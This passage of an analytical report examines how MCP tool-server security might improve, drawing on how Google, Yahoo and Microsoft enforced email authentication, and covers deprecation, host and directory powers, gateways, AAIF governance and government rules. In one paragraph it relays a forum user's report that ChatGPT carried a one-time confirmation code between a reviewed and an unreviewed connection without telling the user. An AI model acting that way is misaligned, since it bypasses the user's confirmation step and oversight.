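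The internet once made a break like this too, when ARPANET's managers turned off its original protocol in 1983. The network had only a few hundred hosts, and the US Defense Department paid for it. Nobody could have done the same ten years later. MCP has many more independent developers than ARPANET had hosts, and its maintainers can't turn off anyone's server, so they can only publish a new version and hope that people move to it.

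The number of versions therefore shows how quickly the maintainers can change the specification, but not how quickly developers update their software. There are already signs of a lag. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced an early method of connecting over the web, but a year later developers were still asking when the old method would be removed. At a maintainers' meeting that month, large companies complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

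The twelve-month rule gives developers a date to plan around, and the leading software kits must mark deprecated features so that programmers see a notice. It also lets the maintainers retire features that cause security trouble. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists sampling among the features they could remove from July 2027. Sampling lets a tool server request text from the client's model, which makes it harder to work out who is trusting whom. But under the new rule, a mistake like batching would normally stay in the specification for at least a year. The rule also does little for developers who neither use the official kits nor read the release notes, because MCP's messages don't indicate which features are deprecated.

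The best reason to expect MCP to improve faster than email did is that tool servers are easier to replace than routers or mail systems. Many are small programs that a developer can rewrite in an afternoon, and two-fifths of one group in Padilla's audit had disappeared within three days. If old servers disappear quickly and new ones are built with current software kits, the share using safer methods could rise even if nobody repairs the old ones.

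A developer who copies an old example, or whose coding agent does, can put an old flaw back online at a new address. The servers that disappear are also unlikely to be the ones companies rely on for payroll or customer records. In an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, a practitioner says the most common problem in long-running MCP installations is instead that companies have no planned process for retiring tools.

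## Whether a few model providers can impose fixes faster than email providers did

Email authentication spread faster once a few large mailbox providers began to refuse mail that lacked it. On 3 October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail from early 2024. Microsoft followed in 2025. The companies behind the most popular AI apps have similar power over tool servers.

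### The bulk-sender rules

Google treats anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail from all of a company's subdomains counts towards the limit, and a sender that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights email abuse, summed up the policy as "No Auth, No Entry". Under the shared rules, bulk senders have to:

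- use both SPF and DKIM
- publish a DMARC record, which may ask receivers to take no action against failing mail
- show readers a sender's domain that matches the one in SPF or DKIM
- send from machines whose names and addresses match in DNS
- let people leave marketing lists with one click
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%

Google exempts forwarded mail and mailing lists, which often fail DMARC, from the matching rule. It also tightened enforcement gradually, stepping up both temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025. A sender that breaks a rule gets an error code that identifies the fault.

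Microsoft moved faster. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced the company's rules on 2 April 2025, and they took effect on 5 May. They apply to domains that send 5,000 or more messages to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail (Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*). Microsoft first planned to put failing mail in the junk folder but decided in late April to reject it. It wanted to "remove any confusion" about why messages went to junk, according to a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. A rejection notice tells the sender there is a problem to fix, while both sender and recipient may overlook a message in the junk folder.

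### What senders did in response

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice (Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*). If the first two figures have the same baseline, Gmail users received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages instead of about 408 billion (265 ÷ 0.65). Google was measuring its own policy, but the change is too large to dismiss.

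DMARC records also became more common. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found valid records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026. Only 22.9% had a policy requesting that receivers quarantine or reject failing mail. In another sample of popular domains, the Internet Society found records on 58.1% and such a policy on 64.0% of those, or about 37% of the whole sample.

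Berezin sees a clear increase in adoption after the 2024 rules but no matching increase in enforcement. Google and Yahoo had required only that domains have a record, and many domain owners did no more than that. Model providers should expect that if a host checks only whether a tool server offers a login, many developers will likewise add one and leave its settings weak.

### Why large receivers waited

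In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), Hu and Wang sent forged messages to their own accounts at 35 popular email services. Forged mail could reach the inbox at 33 of them under some conditions, even though most of the services had the means to detect it. Hu and Wang concluded that providers put delivery first when they couldn't reliably authenticate a message.

In October 2017, 45.0% of the million most popular domains had a valid SPF record and 4.6% had a valid DMARC record. A provider that refused all mail from domains without a valid SPF record would have rejected mail from more than half of them. Its users would probably have blamed the provider for the missing mail.

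Google therefore started with small groups of senders. For years it was strict about unauthenticated mail only when it arrived over IPv6. In 2022 it began to require some authentication more widely. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users then fell by 75%. By September 2023, Gmail was also rejecting mail without SPF or DKIM over IPv4, according to Spam Resource's *Gmail now rejecting unauthenticated mail* (2023). Google asked bulk senders for both, plus DMARC, only after these steps.

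Kumaran said the companies were acting now because threats were growing, a trend he expected generative AI to accelerate, and because good standards were already available (MediaPost's *Spam Free*). But DMARC had been public since 2012, three years before its specification was published as an informational document. The earlier steps mattered because they reduced the amount of legitimate mail that a stricter rule would block.

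### How a dominant receiver changes the sender's decision

In the earlier model of adoption, a party that gained 1 from a security measure and paid 4 for it would not go first. A large receiver can change that by refusing mail. Suppose that reaching all its customers is worth 20 to a company, and that a provider serving a share *g* of those customers starts to require authentication. The company now complies, even if no other sender does, when

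1 + 20*g* > 4

so *g* has to exceed 0.15. A provider with 15% of the customers is about enough. One with 1% adds only 0.2 to the benefit, so senders ignore its rule and its own users lose mail. These numbers are illustrative, but they explain why a small mail server has to wait for everyone else and Gmail doesn't.

Acting together also helped Google and Yahoo, because it combined their market shares and left users annoyed by missing mail with one fewer large provider to switch to. Microsoft could give senders just 33 days' notice, probably because many had already done the work for Google and Yahoo.

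None of the three companies waited for DMARC to reach the standards track. Similarly, a host's developer can stop accepting a deprecated MCP method at any time, because MCP's twelve-month deprecation period applies only to the maintainers.

### Four powers over tool servers

| Power | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing old versions or weak logins | Clients must abandon a login if the login server doesn't advertise PKCE | No measurement |
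| Defaults in official software kits | Four kits supported the July 2026 revision on its first day | Developers could use it at once; no count of how many did |
| Admission to a directory | Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in July 2026 | Wide reach for the listed servers; no measured effect on security |
| Warnings in the host | Hosts must show the full command before a one-click local installation | No measurement |

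The first power is closest to what Google did, and hosts have barely used it. The PKCE rule makes clients refuse some logins, but a login server can advertise PKCE and still accept logins without it. There is no clear example of a major host refusing all servers that use versions of MCP older than a set minimum.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* suggests a reason. In an April 2026 scan, 89.4% of the exposed MCP services reported the March 2025 version. Censys called that the latest stable version, although the maintainers had published two newer ones. The figure may exaggerate the lag, because a server that supports several versions normally replies with whichever one the client requested. But if it is even roughly right, a host that required the November 2025 version would have lost access to most public servers. Anthropic wasn't ready to require the July 2026 version on release day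 either, when its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still "rolling out" across its products.

The software kits were ready sooner. Those for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the revision on 28 July, the day it came out. Model Context Protocol had already released test versions of all four, so the same-day support took weeks of preparation. The Ruby kit later reached the same tier. Cloudflare, which runs software for other companies, also supported the revision from the first day, and Kale reports that its customers Sentry and Linear adopted it right away.

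These kits have nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol, so a safer default in them could reach many developers, but it would not reach servers whose developers never update them. The July revision also required some developers to rewrite code, especially those who had relied on sessions. The download count includes old versions and repeated automatic installations, so it is a poor measure of how many running servers have changed.

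The maintainers could make the kits stricter than the specification. For example, a kit could make every remote server refuse callers without a token unless the developer had declared that server public. Developers could still write their own software, but the easiest way to build a server would also be a safe one. Luckie and colleagues similarly thought that, for routers, defaults would do more than persuasion.

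### What a directory can require

A directory works more like an app store than a mail filter, because the company that runs it can set conditions before people see a server, when the developer has the most reason to meet them. DeFoor Report (2026), a small news publisher, announced in November that both ChatGPT and Claude listed its MCP-based service. The announcement doesn't describe any security review, so it is evidence of the directories' reach but not of their standards.

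On 28 August 2026, *MCP Registry Census* counted 25,423 servers in the official MCP registry, about 27 times as many as Claude's 950. They came from 15,709 publishers, 90% of whom had only one server, and the ten largest had 15.5% of the total. But people use some servers far more than others. Companies' official servers accounted for more than half of downloads in Stein's study, so strict rules for a short list could still protect much of everyday use.

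Users can often connect unlisted servers too. *Security* (2026), a post by the user AldiPower on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a ChatGPT account connected to the same server twice, through the published app from the directory and through a custom connection the user had added in developer mode. When an action needed confirmation, ChatGPT began it through one connection and continued it through the other, carrying over a one-time confirmation code without telling the user. This is one person's report, but a directory's review protects users less if the host mixes reviewed and unreviewed connections in one conversation.

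### Why warnings are the weakest of the four

Only nine of the email services that Hu and Wang tested showed any warning about an unverified sender. When the researchers forged a message from one of the recipient's contacts or from another user of the same service, 25 services made matters worse by displaying the real person's photo, name card or email history.

Hu and Wang then tested warnings on 913 people. The warnings reduced risky behaviour, but they worked less well in a realistic phishing test than in an exercise where people knew they were judging emails. An agent's user is probably more like the people in the realistic test, since someone who wants a flight booked isn't looking for an attack.

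A warning also leaves the decision to someone who can't repair the server. If a host refuses the connection instead, the developer finds out from an error message or from annoyed users. Warnings are still useful before a deadline, when they can push developers to update without cutting anyone off.

### How concentrated agent hosts are

Each domain's public DNS records show which servers receive its mail, and so who runs its email. In July 2026, Google received mail for 21.8% of the popular domains in Berezin's data and Microsoft for 16.8%, a combined 38.6%, compared with 1.9% for the next company. The share of domains that ran their own mail servers had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

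Those figures cover organizations' own domains, a different group from the one the bulk-sender rules protect. Google's rules exclude mail to its business accounts, and Microsoft's apply only to consumer addresses. The figures are still the best available guide to how concentrated email has become.

MCP has no public record like this, since nothing in DNS reveals which host a person uses. Any estimate has to be rough, and it depends on the type of host:

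- **Consumer chat apps** are probably at least as concentrated as mailboxes. A tool server that works in the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft can reach most of their users, so its developer has about as many companies to satisfy as a bulk mailer does.
- **Coding tools and companies' own agents** are probably much less concentrated, because developers can build a host from free software and connect it to any server.

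A company that provides a model doesn't necessarily control the host, the program that connects the model to tools. If a customer's own program connects to a tool server and sends only the resulting text to OpenAI's model, OpenAI can't check which version of MCP the server used or whether it required a login. OpenAI can check only if its own software makes the connection. So the number of companies that make leading models is a poor measure of how many can enforce rules for MCP.

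### Servers and hosts outside their reach

An open-source host can keep accepting servers that ChatGPT and Claude refuse. Even if its developers add a stricter rule, users can remove it. Email senders can't avoid Gmail's rules this way, because they have to follow them to reach anyone who uses Gmail.

Model providers could also impose fixes on some private servers. Anthropic is testing tunnels that connect Claude to servers inside a company's network without exposing those servers to the public internet. Since Claude is still the host, Anthropic could refuse to connect to an outdated one. A company that uses its own host has to set its own rules.

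One way for a company to impose fixes is a gateway, a program that stands between agents and all the company's tool servers. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends a gateway that rejects any call without a valid token for the right server. The gateway can also pin approved tool descriptions. It applies one rule to every server behind it, so the company doesn't have to wait for each developer. The July 2026 revision made this easier by putting the tool's name in the header of each request.

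Neither a host nor a gateway can repair a server that nobody maintains. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers are unmaintained and advises organizations to choose supported ones. A host or gateway could protect users by refusing to connect to an abandoned server, but the users would lose the tool.

### What a strict host could lose

Suppose that 5% of tool servers fail a new rule, and that each user has five servers, a number Dhamsania considers normal for a working team. If the failures are spread at random, the chance that a user loses at least one tool is

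1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A rule that affects one server in 20 would therefore disrupt almost one user in four. Some of those users might move to a host that still runs the failing servers. Fewer users would be affected if the failing servers were mostly unpopular, which a host could check in its usage data before setting a deadline.

Mailbox providers had the same fear and reduced it by announcing their rules together. The largest agent hosts, which already meet through the AAIF, could likewise agree on a date after which they would all refuse, for example, login servers that leave out the issuer identifier. Their main reason to hesitate would be that each could gain users from the others by being the last to comply.

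A small group can also prevent a change as quickly as it can make one. Anthropic had the power to change how the official kits launch local servers, but declined when OX Security asked it to. OX's main proposal would have broken existing setups, and Bucknall and colleagues add that such a change becomes harder to coordinate as MCP grows.

### Who makes decisions about MCP

Bucknall and colleagues examined the charters and rules behind MCP and compared them with those of the IETF.

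| | MCP and the AAIF | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Anyone can contribute to MCP; companies pay for AAIF membership | Anyone can join; there is no formal membership |
| Choosing leaders | MCP's leaders join by invitation; each top-tier AAIF member appoints its own representatives | Ten randomly drawn contributors appoint most leaders |
| Length of service | Two lead maintainers serve for life | Mostly two-year terms |
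| Removing a leader | Contributors have no procedure for this | 20 eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote |

The AAIF's top tier, platinum, has eight members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the governing board and one on the technical committee. All members of the next tier, gold, share a single board seat, and the lower tiers have none.

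For the AAIF's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, new policies, extra platinum seats and new projects, because they are platinum members that contributed projects. Bucknall and colleagues found that the Linux Foundation's comparable funds had no similar veto period and no cap on top-tier seats.

Ordinary changes to MCP are decided by its two lead maintainers, who have "ultimate authority", and six core maintainers, all of whom work for the eight platinum companies. The veto doesn't cover these changes, so a company that wanted a stricter login rule in the specification would have to persuade these eight people, whatever the AAIF's board thought. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's own governance. The veto would matter more if the board tried to set a security policy for all its projects.

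The IETF is less open in practice than in theory. Companies pay many of its participants, and the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say its confrontational culture keeps non-profit groups away. But unlike MCP's contributors, IETF participants can replace leaders who ignore them.

### Speed and accountability

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their two main concerns may conflict. They want agent protocols to become secure before changes get too expensive, and a small group with firm control may be best able to achieve that. They also worry that the group could favour its employers' products or refuse a security measure that its employers dislike, though they don't accuse anyone of having done so.

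To explain the conflict, they borrow three ideas from political science. Input legitimacy depends on whose views count in a decision, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and answerable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve the people affected. A quick, effective security fix would improve output legitimacy but not the other two. Vivien Schmidt, a theorist they cite, argues that a bad process can undermine trust even in good results.

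The evidence from email is mixed. The open process at the IETF took about seven years to revise DMARC, while the fast change came from companies that answered only to their customers and shareholders. Small operators had no vote on Google's rules, and, as Berezin points out, they have more trouble delivering mail as the industry adapts to its two largest providers. But the fast change also eliminated 265 billion unauthenticated messages, which few people would want back.

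Email at least divided the work between the IETF, which wrote the standard, and the mailbox providers, which decided when to enforce it. With MCP, the companies whose employees write the specification also run some of the largest hosts. Developers who disagree can copy MCP and start a rival protocol, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt it could compete, because many of its likely backers already support MCP through the AAIF.

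A project can hold its leaders accountable without putting every security fix to a vote. PyTorch, a machine-learning project with a lead-maintainer model similar to MCP's, lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove the leader. Contributors to Kubernetes, a project for running software across many machines, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. MCP could adopt a procedure for removing its two lead maintainers and publish its reasons for rejecting serious security proposals without losing much speed. But under the current rules, the lead maintainers would have to propose the removal procedure themselves.

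### What governments can require

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to publish DMARC records within 90 days and to request rejection of failing mail within a year. That was stricter than Google's later rule, which accepts a policy requesting no action on failing mail. The government could demand more because it was ordering its own agencies.

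The US government has so far mostly given advice on MCP. In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA recommends that organizations strictly review the code of tool servers, run servers locally where possible and keep an internal registry of approved ones. It also criticizes MCP because the protocol neither requires access tokens to expire nor gives developers a standard way to revoke them. Nobody has to follow the guidance, and NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage.

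Government buyers could turn such advice into contract terms. An agency could refuse to buy an agent product unless its tokens expire, its servers reject tokens meant for other services, and someone has committed to maintaining those servers. A supplier that met those terms for one large customer might well offer the same version to others. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that agencies and large companies require certification for critical servers, but say the specification must first define what a secure server has to do.

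The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but it covers digital products in general and doesn't mention MCP. It requires products on the EU market to have secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access, and most of these duties apply from December 2027. The law would probably cover a desktop host or a local tool server that a company sells. It largely excludes stand-alone web services and free software that nobody offers commercially, so many of the servers in the public registry would probably fall outside it.
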